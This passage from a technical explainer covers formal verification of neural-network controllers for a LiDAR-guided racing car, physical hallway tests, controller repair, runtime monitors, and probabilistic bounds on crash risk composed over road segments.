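One run is enough for the repeating step, because the scan in a straight corridor does not depend on how far along the car is. That run took 0.04 hours (about two and a half minutes). The controller with true-state information needed a small change for the same argument to work, because its inputs include distances to the corners of the next turn, which shrink as the car approaches. The change caps the distances along the road at 5 m, so the inputs stay the same wherever the car is along a straight.

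### When a run fails

A failed run may reveal a real danger or only an error in the overapproximation. A run can also fail because it takes too long or the software crashes, which gives no information about the car.

Simulation can settle some of these cases. If a simulated drive that starts in the failed piece ends in a crash, the danger is real, at least in the model. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how CORA, a verification program from the Technical University of Munich, automates this check. CORA simulates random drives, and if one breaks the rule, it computes a reachable set around that drive to make sure that rounding in the simulation did not cause the violation. If every simulated drive is safe, it remains unknown whether the piece is safe.

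Their test problems include both kinds of failure. For a simple model of an aeroplane, three programs found flights that leave the permitted range, so more computing could not produce a proof. For one controller that balances a double pendulum, CORA reached no conclusion. Two other programs proved that controller safe after cutting the starting set into 225 and 72 pieces, so CORA's failure came from its overapproximation.

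Cutting the failed piece into smaller ones is usually the first thing to try, since it requires no new training. If the racing car's 5 mm squares became 2.5 mm squares, each turn would have 4,000 instances. Halving the range of all four state variables would split each piece into sixteen. Marzari and colleagues point out that the number of runs can grow exponentially in the worst case. Subdividing only the pieces that failed adds fewer runs, and smaller pieces may also have fewer branches.

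The engineer cannot simply leave out a piece of the entry region that cannot be verified. In the racing car study, every exit region converts to the full entry region of the next segment, so a car could arrive in the missing piece from any segment. Even if 999 of the 1,000 instances for a turn succeed, roads that contain that turn are not guaranteed safe unless the engineer can also show that no car ever arrives in the remaining piece.

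If smaller pieces don't help, the controller may be too sensitive. Ivanov and colleagues penalised hard steering in their case study partly to get smoother networks that are easier to verify.

A more systematic option is to train the network on whole sets of inputs at a time, so that nearby states lead to similar commands. One of the 2026 test problems compares two controllers of the same size, one trained in the usual way and one on sets, for a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without touching an obstacle. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA needed 411.6 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, needed 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the other. A third program, JuliaReach, could verify only the controller trained on sets. These results come from one small task, but the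 difference is large enough that an engineer with a 19-day proof should probably try training on sets before buying more computers.

### Verification tools since 2021

Several newer programs do not translate the network into differential equations. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express pass Taylor models through the layers of the network directly. NNV, developed at Vanderbilt University, represents the possible outputs of each layer with a flexible type of polyhedron called a star set. The original Verisig and NNV took part in the first round of the yearly comparison in 2019. None of these programs took part in 2026. The four entrants that year were CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and the Georgia Institute of Technology's immrax.

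Of the twelve test problems, the one most like the racing car is a simple car with four state variables that has to reach a small target area after ten seconds. Its controller gives a command every 0.2 seconds, so a run covers fifty commands, about as many as the 90-degree turn. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach took 7.1 seconds on this problem, CORA 8.0 and CROWN-Reach 10.5. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that a program called Sherlock took 329 seconds in 2019, but it ran on an ordinary desktop processor, so part of the improvement is due to hardware.

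The simple car has no LiDAR, and its network receives the position, heading and speed directly. Its few seconds for fifty commands are therefore more fairly compared with the 258 seconds for the true-state racing car than with the hours that Verisig needed for one 5 mm square. None of the twelve competition problems includes a laser scan or a track with walls, and none of their networks has more than twelve inputs, while the racing car's has 21. The competition results therefore do not show how long the problem that took 36,500 hours in 2021 would take today.

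VerticalCAS, one of the test problems, resembles the mode predictor. This aircraft collision-avoidance system has nine networks, and the advisory from the previous second determines which network computes the next one. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports this kind of switching as standard, so their developers wrote special programs for it. CROWN-Reach avoids branches by checking at every step that only one advisory is possible. This check would not work for the racing car, because its mode predictor gives different outputs for neighbouring states, and the proof has to cover all of those outputs.

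Progress from one year to the next is modest. The twelve problems were the same as in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), and Sasaki and colleagues found that the returning programs could solve essentially the same ones in 2026 as in 2025. The clearest gains were in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

Long drives with frequent commands remain difficult to verify. In another problem, a network balances a pole on a cart for ten seconds, sending a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 commands. CORA could verify this only when the range of each starting variable was reduced to 40% of its intended size, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the many exchanges between network and cart caused the difficulty. A lap of a racing track at ten commands per second also takes several hundred commands, so dividing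 the road into segments would still be useful with the programs of 2026.

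## Comparing the proof with a real car and extending it to new road shapes

The segment proofs apply to a mathematical model, and the compositional study tested its combined controller only in simulation. The evidence from a physical car comes from the earlier case study, in which Ivanov and colleagues drove a car through a single 90-degree right turn using one network at a time. The car had no mode predictor and never entered a second turn, so those runs test the models of the car and sensor, which both studies share, but not the joining of proofs.

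### Twelve controllers in a real hallway

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one, but it contained reflective surfaces. When a laser ray bounces off such a surface, the scan shows no obstacle in that direction. The team tested twelve networks, all with 21 rays. Each network drove ten runs of seven seconds with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten more in the unmodified hallway. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

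| Training algorithm | Neurons per layer | Verified? | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 64 | yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG | 64 | no | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | no | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | no | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | no | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | yes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
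| TD3 | 64 | yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | no (software crash) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe, and the training algorithm made almost no difference (54 of 60 for DDPG, 55 of 60 for TD3). In the unmodified hallway, only 76 of 120 runs were safe. The TD3 networks were still safe in 54 of 60 runs, but the DDPG networks were safe in only 22 of 60.

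If each turn independently carried a 9% risk of a crash, a car would complete ten turns without crashing only 38% of the time. The composition theorem covers roads of any length, but only if the sensor model holds at every step.

### How well verification predicted crashes

If the model were exact, the seven verified networks would never have crashed. With the surfaces covered, they crashed in 6 of 70 runs. Ivanov and colleagues attribute these crashes to LiDAR faults that they could not completely eliminate, and they show an example of a faulty scan. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the covered hallway never fully satisfied the proof's assumptions.

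With the surfaces covered, the verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the five unverified networks in 45 of 50 (90%). The second percentage stays the same without the network that lacks a proof only because the software crashed. These runs are good evidence that the LiDAR model describes this hallway well when few rays reflect, but not that a network with a proof drives better than one without. They support a weaker conclusion than the authors draw, which is that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance" when the LiDAR model is accurate.

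In the unmodified hallway, one of the two verified DDPG networks was safe in 0 of 10 runs and the other in 2, while two DDPG networks that Verisig could not verify were each safe in 8 of 10. These results are consistent with the proofs because the model contains no reflections, but they show that a proof under one sensor model can be a very poor guide to behaviour under another.

The size of the pieces that verification needed looks like a better guide. Each of the five networks that Verisig could verify in 0.5 cm pieces was safe in 9 of 10 unmodified runs, while the two with the poor results needed 0.2 cm pieces. Ivanov and colleagues interpret small pieces as a sign that a network may be less robust to disturbed inputs. But the five networks were trained with TD3 and the two with DDPG, so the piece size may only reflect the training algorithm. The two unverified DDPG networks with 8 safe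 runs each also don't fit the pattern.

The physical test was also less strict than the proof. The proof required the car to stay 0.3 m from the walls, whereas a real run in which the car came within 5 cm of a wall still counted as safe.

### Simulating the missing rays

A missing ray gives the same reading as a long open corridor. When the car is in the middle of the track, a ray pointing straight at the side wall should return 0.75 m, but a reflection changes this to the maximum of 5 m, so the network receives a scan that shows an opening in a solid wall.

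To find out whether such faults explain the crashes, Ivanov and colleagues tested four of the networks in simulation with five random rays removed around the turn. They had recorded a similar pattern before a real crash.

| Network | Safe in simulation with five missing rays | Safe in the unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons (verified) | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons (not verified) | 51% | 4 of 10 |
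| TD3, 64 neurons (verified) | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons (verified) | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The percentages differ, but the networks rank in nearly the same order in simulation as in the real hallway, so missing rays are a convincing explanation.

These four networks cannot be proved safe in a model that includes the faults, because even the best one crashed in 17% of the simulated runs. The team tried to train a network that tolerates the faults, but neither training algorithm produced one. Such a network would also be hard to verify, because there are 20,349 ways to choose five missing rays out of 21, and the missing rays can change from one command to the next.

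Later studies of the same car tried to describe the faults more accurately. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) compares two fault models. One drops five random rays for a whole run, which the paper calls crude because a real ray can disappear and return as the car moves. The other is a generative network trained on the real scans to produce the readings expected at each position. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats the reflections as adversarial noise and uses a classifier to model them for verification. Other methods measure how often perception fails and account for that error in a probabilistic guarantee.

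### Assumptions to check before relying on the proof

Reflections are only one way a real car can differ from the model. Anyone judging such a proof should check at least the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Effect on the guarantee if it is false |
|---|---|
| The walls are straight and exactly 1.5 m apart, with corners at fixed positions | The road does not consist of the listed segments, so the theorem does not apply. If one wall is 5 cm closer, a ray at 80 degrees to the perpendicular reads 29 cm less. |
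| The throttle is constant and the car enters every segment at 2.4 m/s | The car is outside the entry region, even if it is slower than expected. The controller does not measure speed, so it cannot correct for the difference directly. |
| The tyres do not slip | The car can leave the computed set of positions. The bicycle model works reasonably well below 5 m/s, so the guarantee does not extend to racing speeds. |
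| Every LiDAR reading is exact | The network receives scans that the proof does not cover, and its commands may differ from then on. |
| There are no other vehicles or obstacles | Another car changes the scan and is something to hit. The safety property concerns only walls, so hitting a parked car would not contradict the theorem. |
| The controller reads 21 rays at fixed angles | A crooked sensor changes all the readings. A controller with more rays is a different controller and needs its own proof. |
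| Commands come every tenth of a second, without delay | A delay of 0.05 seconds moves the car 12 cm before the steering changes. |
| The car starts inside the narrow entry region | No proof covers the first segment. |

The theorem doesn't cover a car whose readings are wrong by even a millimetre. The overapproximation may leave some room for small errors, but the proof doesn't establish how much. An engineer who expects errors of up to 1 cm can add that range to every reading in the model and run the verification again. The extra uncertainty would make the proof take longer.

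A violation can also affect the guarantee after it has ended. Suppose a reflection causes the car to veer 10 cm off its line in a turn without crashing. The car may then leave the turn outside the exit region, in which case no proof covers the next segment, even if the sensor works perfectly there. The guarantee resumes only if the car later starts a segment inside the entry region, with a stored mode prediction that the proof covers.

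The assumption about obstacles matters more because there are few rays. At a distance of 3 m, neighbouring rays are 60 cm apart, so a person could stand between them without changing any reading.

### Adding a sixth kind of segment

The list of segments is an assumption, and an engineer may want to extend it, for example with a 60-degree right turn. Ivanov and colleagues do not describe how to do this, but most of the steps can be derived from their conditions and training procedure.

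The engineer first has to model the walls of the new turn and work out which wall each ray can hit, then train a steering network for the turn. Every car that enters the turn from the shared entry region must return to that same region. Adding a sixth kind of segment raises the number of possible joins from 25 to 36, so the engineer has 11 new joins to check. Finally, the new turn needs its own driving proof.

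The mode predictor also has to change. The new-mode network has to learn a sixth output, the five existing exit detectors need examples from the new turn, and the engineer must train a sixth detector.

Because the driving condition applies to the full controller, an engineer who retrains the predictor would have to verify all five existing segments again, including the four turns, which took 36,500 hours. The retrained networks might output "60-degree right" in the middle of an old 90-degree turn, a possibility the old proof does not cover. Ivanov and colleagues do not discuss this need to repeat the verification.

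The method is therefore much more modular for laying out roads than for extending the controller. The variant that receives the car's true position and mode avoids this problem because its predictor never changes. If the new turn fits the shared entry region, the old proofs remain valid.

An engineer might try to keep the old proofs valid by leaving the existing networks unchanged and adding a separate detector for the new turn. The engineer would then have to prove that this detector never responds to any scan from the old segments' reachable sets, which involves only one network and is much easier than a closed-loop proof. However, a car leaving the new turn could carry the stored prediction "60-degree right" into the next segment, a case the old proofs do not cover. The engineer would also have to show that the prediction always changes to a suitable old one before the car enters the next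 segment, or verify the old segments again with the extra starting case.

Changing the lane width means redoing even more of the work. If every road becomes 1.4 m wide, all the walls move, which changes the scans and the forbidden zones. The existing networks may still drive well, but the engineer has to search for new entry and exit regions and repeat every driving proof.

A guarantee for any constant width between 1.4 and 1.6 m is even harder, because the width becomes another uncertain quantity. Cutting that range into 5 mm slices would multiply the number of verification instances by 40. If each instance took as long as before, the four turns would need almost 1.5 million hours, or about two years on the 80-core machine. A road whose width changes partway along would also need transition segments, since the LiDAR can detect a step in the wall before the car reaches it.

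### Repairing a controller without breaking what works

Changing a network, whether to handle a new segment or to respond to a failed proof, can make previously safe behaviour unsafe. *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) addresses this for a special network architecture by correcting the controller at one counterexample while keeping it safe when it starts from any of its original starting states.

*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) presents a more general method. It divides the starting states into small regions, runs Verisig on each one, and protects those that pass. The repair program then makes small random changes to the network's parameters to fix regions where simulated runs fail. It rejects any change that causes a failure from any of the 100 states sampled in each protected region. At the end, Verisig checks every region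 again.

One test used an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe for 30 seconds. Its network has two layers of 32 neurons, like those in the racing car's mode predictor, but only two inputs. Of the 2,000 starting regions, 141 passed verification and 896 contained failures. Repair fixed 730 of the failing regions both with and without protection, but it broke 9 of the 141 verified regions without protection and none with it.

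In the second test, a car has to climb out of a valley. Protected repair broke none of the 366 verified regions but fixed only 123 of the 523 failing ones, while unprotected repair fixed 189 and broke 29.

A region counts as "fixed" if 100 sampled runs from it succeeded. The number of underwater regions with a proof rose only from 141 to 173, so most of the repaired regions still have no guarantee. The protection also relies on samples, so the final verification is necessary. One round takes about 130 hours of computing for the underwater vehicle. Using this method on the racing car would make the second round of proofs more likely to succeed, but not shorter.

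*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) repairs parts of a controller instead of changing the whole network. Its controllers divide the possible states into cells and give one fixed command in each cell. When a reachability computation touches the unsafe set, the program, ReachECO, searches for a better command in the cell just before the problem. If no command there is early enough to help, it goes back another step. It then changes only the selected cells, so it only has to recompute reachable sets from the first step that the change affects.

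In one test with a simple car, 1,000 simulated drives were safe, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and obtained a proof in 42 seconds. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cells may have been dangerous only in the overapproximation. In a cruise-control test where the program also had information on which states make a collision unavoidable, ReachECO changed about 8% of the controller, compared with 97% when the team retrained the same type of controller on the failures.

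This kind of local repair would suit the racing car's proofs, because the proof for any instance whose reachable set never touches a changed cell would remain valid. But the racing car's networks don't divide their inputs into cells, and dividing each of the 21 readings into just ten levels would create $10^{21}$ cells. Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few state variables and name larger systems as the main challenge. Even a small repair might also affect several segments, because the first part of a turn produces the same scans as a straight.

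### Detecting a broken assumption while driving

Repair works for faults that engineers know about, but a change made after the proof, such as a newly installed reflective door, requires a monitor. This is a program that checks during the drive whether the conditions for safety still hold.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives such a monitor from the proof. The method analyses everything except the perception network and computes the weakest assumption about that network's outputs under which the system is safe. Proving that the network always satisfies this assumption is infeasible, so a monitor checks the network's outputs during operation. This works best when perception is a separate component. But the racing car's steering networks turn scans directly into commands, and the only output comparable to a perception network's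 is the predicted segment.

Another approach predicts how the current drive will end. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, start from the observation that an offline proof may rest on a model that does not capture the real system. Their monitor uses recorded runs to train a program that predicts the system's next states, and further runs to measure how much the predicted safety margin exceeds the actual one. With $k$ of these calibration runs and a permitted error rate $\delta$, the monitor sorts the $k$ errors and takes the one in position

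$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

Suppose there are 99 calibration runs and the permitted error rate is 5%, so $p$ is 95, and the 95th smallest error is 8 cm. If the monitor predicts that the car will come no closer than 25 cm to a wall, the actual distance will be at least 17 cm with a probability of at least 95%, which satisfies the 15 cm limit in the compositional study. A prediction of 20 cm would lower that bound to 12 cm and should trigger an alarm.

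The guarantee holds on average over many drives, and only if the calibration runs come from the same conditions as the drive. If the engineer calibrated the monitor in the covered hallway, the 95% guarantee would not apply in the unmodified one. The method also requires observing the system's states, so the racing car would need a separate measurement of its position.

A program could use the exact sensor model for a more direct check, although this is only a suggestion here. In a known segment, all 21 readings depend on only three unknowns: the car's two coordinates and its heading. A scan with several false openings will often fit no possible position and heading, and the program could then raise an alarm. The check would be least reliable near a turn, where some readings of 5 m are correct.

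An alarm is useful only if the car can still respond safely. The verified controller cannot brake, and its throttle is fixed. According to the car's equations, if the throttle were reduced from 16 to 4, the car would roll another $2.4/1.633 \approx 1.5$ m before stopping, which is about the width of the track. Stopping safely would therefore need a separate controller, with its own proof that also covers alarms in the middle of a turn.

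## Bounding the crash probability when perception makes errors

The driving condition requires success from every state in the entry region, so it fails if a crash is possible from any of them. A small network with an exact sensor model can meet that standard, but a large network that sometimes misreads its input usually can't. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network from Boeing, uses camera pictures of a taxiway to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. Watson and colleagues report that it gets the heading right for 91.25% of pictures taken in bright light but only 53.87% of those taken in the dark.

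A worst-case proof has to allow for every possible misreading at every step, including twenty heading estimates in a row that err to the same side, which would steer the aircraft off the taxiway. The proof would also need a formula for the picture the camera takes from each position, which is far harder to write than a formula for the distance along a laser ray. An engineer can still try to prove a limit on how often the system fails.

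### A table of mistakes for each kind of segment

Watson and colleagues start by measuring the perception network's mistakes. For each kind of segment $e$ and each true state $s$, they run the network on a sample of sensor readings and count how often it produces each output $y$. Dividing the counts $C_e(s,y)$ by their total gives a probability:

$$\alpha_e(s)(y) = \frac{C_e(s,y)}{\sum_{y'} C_e(s,y')}$$

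This table replaces the sensor and the network in the analysis, so the size of the network no longer matters. Each condition needs its own table because the error rate can differ greatly between conditions. With the aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet's output for bright pictures was correct 964 times and wrongly showed the aircraft turned to one particular side 44 times. For dark pictures, it was correct 499 times and made the same error 621 times.

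Combining the table with the controller and the equations of motion gives a Markov chain, a model that moves between a finite number of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the sum of $\alpha_e(s)(y)$ over all outputs $y$ for which the controller's command takes the car from $s$ to $s'$. A failed car stays in an error state forever.

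If $P_e$ is the matrix of these probabilities and a segment lasts $H$ steps, the matrix power $P_e^H$ describes the whole segment. Watson and colleagues split it into two parts, which they call the segment's summary:

$$P_e^H = \begin{bmatrix} A & b \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The entry $A(s,s')$ is the probability that a car starting the segment in $s$ finishes it in $s'$ without failing, and $b(s)$ is the probability that it fails on the way. If the row vector $x$ contains the probabilities of the possible starting states, the car fails with probability $x \cdot b$. For two segments in succession, the combined summary is

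$$(A_1A_2,\ \ b_1 + A_1b_2)$$

where $b_1$ covers failures in the first segment, and $A_1b_2$ covers cars that survive it and fail in the next one. Adding a segment to the road therefore takes only a matrix multiplication.

### Two states worked by hand

An example from the paper has two ordinary states and the summary

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{bmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.1 \end{bmatrix}$$

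Suppose the first state means "near the wall" and the second means "in the middle of the lane". A car near the wall then has a 20% chance of failing in the segment, compared with 10% for a car in the middle.

Suppose the car is equally likely to start in either state. It fails with probability $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$. It finishes near the wall with probability 0.40 and in the middle with probability 0.45. Given that it survives, it is near the wall with probability $0.40 / 0.85 \approx 0.47$ and in the middle with probability $0.45 / 0.85 \approx 0.53$.

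In a second segment of the same kind, the survivors fail with probability 0.147, so the total failure probability over both segments is $1 - 0.85 \times 0.853 = 0.275$. The composition formula $b + Ab$ gives 0.34 for a start near the wall and 0.21 for a start in the middle, which also average to 0.275.

### The racing car on fixed tracks

Watson and colleagues applied the method to a simplified F1Tenth car on three kinds of segment: left turns, right turns and straights. A perception network with two layers of 128 neurons estimates the car's state from 21 LiDAR readings, and a hand-written controller then chooses the steering command. A run fails if the car leaves the track or doesn't finish a segment within 30 steps, so the probabilities below cover getting stuck as well as crashing.

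Each column of the table assumes that the car starts as described with at least 90% probability. In the remaining cases, it may start up to two grid cells from the middle and up to 45 degrees off course. Linear programming finds the starting distribution with the highest failure probability.

| Sequence of segments | Middle of the track, pointing straight | Within one cell of the middle | Two cells to the right |
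|---|---|---|---|
| Four right turns | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Four left turns | 0.338 | 0.586 | 0.804 |
| Four straights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.203 |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 | 0.522 | 0.513 |

The last row shows why the method tracks the whole distribution of states. Its first three segments are the same as in the row above, where the probability of failure over all four segments is at most 0.060. At least 48% of the cars that reach the final left turn must therefore fail in it, yet only 34% of cars fail over four left turns in succession. A right turn probably leaves the car in positions that are bad for starting a left turn. Multiplying average survival rates for each kind of segment would miss this effect.

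Building all the racing-car summaries took 361 seconds on one thread of an ordinary laptop, and computing every value in the table took less than 0.2 seconds.

Sequences of lighting conditions work the same way. From a good start, the TaxiNet aircraft failed with a probability of at most 0.030 over two stretches in bright light and 0.551 over two in the dark. A single table built from all the pictures gave a bound of 0.307, which is misleading for both conditions.

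### Segments in any order

These calculations require the track to be known in advance. For an unknown track, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the starting distribution that every kind of segment preserves. Suppose that, from any distribution that satisfies the condition, each kind of segment fails with probability at most $e$ and leaves the surviving cars in a distribution that satisfies it again. The failure probability over $k$ segments, in any order, is then at most

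$$1 - (1-e)^k$$

The proof is by induction. At least a fraction $1-e$ of the cars survive the first segment. The survivors meet the condition, so at least a fraction $1-e$ of them survive the next segment, whatever kind it is. The preserved condition plays the same role as the shared entry region in the non-probabilistic theorem.

In the two-state example, the paper's condition is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The segment does preserve this. If the probability of starting near the wall is $x_1$, then the surviving cars are near the wall with probability

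$$x_1' = \frac{0.2 + 0.4\,x_1}{0.9 - 0.1\,x_1}$$

which rises from 0.37 to 0.58 as $x_1$ goes from 0.3 to 0.7. But the paper's value of $e = 0.15$ for this condition is a mistake. The failure probability is $0.1 + 0.1\,x_1$, which reaches 0.17 at $x_1 = 0.7$. The value 0.15 is correct for the stricter condition $x_1 \le 0.5$, which the segment also preserves, since $x_1'$ is then at most 0.47. Requiring $x_1 \le 0.4$ would lower $e$ to 0.14, but a group of cars that starts at 0.4 ends at 0.42, so the rule no longer applies.

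The search for a usable condition starts by choosing a value of $e$ and taking all distributions from which every kind of segment fails with probability at most $e$. Z3, an automatic solver, then checks whether every segment preserves this condition. If not, the search repeats with a higher $e$.

For the TaxiNet aircraft in constant bright light, the method proves a bound of $e = 0.01$ for each 20-step segment. The bound grows to about 0.10 after ten segments and 0.63 after a hundred. To keep it below 0.05 for a hundred segments, $e$ must be about 0.0005, or one failure in 2,000 segments. For any $e$ above zero, the bound approaches 1 as the road gets longer, so it eventually guarantees almost nothing.

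For the racing car, $e$ is 0 on tracks made only of straights, so the guarantee holds for any number of them. With right turns and straights in any order, the smallest $e$ for which a useful condition was found is 0.13. This bounds the crash probability at 0.43 after four segments and 0.75 after ten. Adding left turns raises $e$ to 0.74, which gives a bound of 0.93 after two segments.

Part of this weakness arises because the rule assumes the worst distribution that the condition allows for every segment, although the cars may rarely be in such a distribution. The exact calculation for four right turns gave 0.069, though from a narrower set of starts. However, the failure rate on left turns is a real problem in the model, and the authors conclude that a designer should concentrate on those turns or restrict the car to tracks without them.

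### What the simplified model leaves out

The 361 seconds are not comparable with the 36,500 hours of the 2021 proof because the two models differ too much. Watson and colleagues' car has a perfect mode predictor, moves one grid cell per step, and always has a heading that is a multiple of 45 degrees. Its controller drives every sequence safely from a straight start when given the car's true state, so failures from a straight start come entirely from misread scans.

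The error rates come from 1,000 simulated scans for each state and kind of segment, separate from an equally large set of simulated scans used for training. The analysis treats the measured rates as exact, so it assigns a probability of zero to any output that never occurred in the sample. But 1,000 scans without a particular mistake only show, with 95% confidence, that its true rate is below about 0.3%. The zero for straight segments therefore means only that no combination of the recorded mistakes leads to a failure.

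The Markov chain also assumes that, given the car's state, a mistake at one step doesn't make the same mistake more likely at the next. Reflective surfaces like those in the real hallway can break this assumption, because the same ray may stay missing for several commands. Watson and colleagues recommend taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt" and plan to extend the method to continuous states.

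### Limiting the size of perception errors

Another approach keeps the car's motion continuous and puts a statistical bound on its perception error. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equations of motion as the racing car and a simulated scan with 21 rays. Its perception system combines a neural network with a particle filter, which maintains 2,000 guesses about the car's position and selects those that match the scans. The system estimates how far the car's position and heading deviate from a reference path through one turn. The controller then steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the sum of these two deviations.

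In the simulated drives, most of the large perception errors occurred near the corner. A single limit for the whole turn would have to allow for those errors everywhere. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the floor plan into boxes $S_1, \dots, S_M$ and give each box its own limit $\eta_i$. For each recorded drive, they take the largest perception error inside the box. They sort these values and apply conformal prediction, the same counting rule that Lindemann and colleagues use for their runtime monitor. With a permitted failure rate of $\alpha_i$ in box $i$, this gives

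$$\Pr\big[\,\text{every perception error in } S_i \text{ is at most } \eta_i \text{ during the drive}\,\big] \ge 1 - \alpha_i$$

The $\alpha_i$ are chosen to sum to 5%, so the probability that at least one limit fails is at most 5%. Verisig then computes the reachable sets, allowing any perception error between $-\eta_i$ and $\eta_i$ whenever the car may be in box $i$. The whole drive therefore stays inside these sets with a probability of at least 95%.

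Dividing the track into boxes means each box's error limit must cover a larger share of the drives. With 1,000 drives and one box, the limit is the 951st smallest error. With nine boxes that share the 5% equally, each limit is the 996th smallest, if every drive passes through every box. The division helps only if the errors in most boxes are small enough to offset this stricter requirement. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate solutions, chooses where to cut the track and how to divide the 5%.

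The experiment used 4,000 simulated drives of 50 steps each, starting from a 0.2 by 1 m box in the first hallway. It used 1,000 drives to choose the boxes, 1,000 to set the error limits, and 2,000 to test them. The comparison method sets a different error limit for each time step instead of for each place.

| | Limits by place, nine boxes | Limits by time, best result |
|---|---|---|
| Total area of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
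| Smallest proved distance from a wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Test drives within the error limits | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Verification time | 212.5 hours | 195.5 hours |

Geng and colleagues describe their reachable sets as significantly smaller in both experiments. For the racing car, the area differs by only about half a percent, and the gain in wall distance is about a centimetre. The other experiment, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill using camera images, supports the claim better because the total size fell by about a fifth, from 5.508 to 4.360.

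Verification is slow because the controller has only two commands, so the computation splits into two branches whenever the estimated error could be either positive or negative. To limit the number of branches, the method merges similar ones into a larger set that contains them all. With at most 25 branches per step, verification took 49.3 hours and proved a wall distance of only 8.99 cm. With 100, it took 109.4 hours and proved 20.95 cm. Allowing 500 branches tripled the time without improving that distance.

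This method handles persistent faults better than a Markov chain does because it counts a whole drive as one observation, so errors within a drive can depend on each other in any way. But, as with the runtime monitor, the guarantee applies only to drives from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Geng and colleagues verify a single turn. Joining several such results would require each exit set to fit inside the next entry region. It would also require either calibration drives that reflect the possible arrivals or a bound that holds from every entry state, because the cars that arrive there might be distributed differently from those in the recorded drives.

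### Certificates whose probabilities multiply

A certificate that holds from every starting state avoids this problem. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) trains a controller together with a function $V$ that gives each state a number. The method doesn't cover perception errors directly, because the controller receives the exact state and the randomness comes from disturbances to the motion. It does show how to combine probabilistic proofs for separate stages.

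The function, which they call a reach-avoid supermartingale, is never negative and must satisfy four further conditions:

1. $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
2. $V$ is at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state, where $\lambda$ is greater than 1.
3. Outside the target, $V$ never falls below some fixed positive number.
4. Outside the target, wherever $V$ is at most $\lambda$, its expected value after the next step is at most $\gamma V$, where $\gamma$ is below 1.

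A gambler who starts with one coin and loses on average at every bet has at most a $1/\lambda$ chance of ever holding $\lambda$ coins. Similarly, if $V$ starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches $\lambda$ is at most $1/\lambda$. If it never does, the system has to reach the target, because the expected value of $V$ keeps shrinking but can't approach zero outside the target.

Žikelić and colleagues improve this bound by using the fact that $V$ can't jump from 1 to $\lambda$ in one step. If it needs at least $N$ steps, its expected value has shrunk by a factor of $\gamma^N$ in the meantime, and the system reaches the target safely with a probability of at least

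$$1 - \frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}$$

In their example with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 100$, the guaranteed success rate rises from 99% to almost 99.9%.

They compose the stages by multiplying the guaranteed success rates along a route. This is valid because each certificate holds from every state in its starting region, so it doesn't matter where in that region the previous stage ended. Not having to pass a distribution from one stage to the next makes the composition simpler than with Watson and colleagues' summaries, but it can make the bound looser.

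Their experiment has nine rooms in a square grid. An agent must get from one corner room to the opposite corner without touching the walls, while random noise disturbs every step. A single controller trained for the whole task sometimes hit a wall, and the attempt to certify one directly timed out. The program then tried to train and certify separate controllers for moves between rooms, allowing four hours for each. The successful certificates guaranteed success probabilities of at least 57.7% to 75.1%, depending on the move. The best route has three stages, with guarantees of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which give a guarantee of 33.0% for the whole route.

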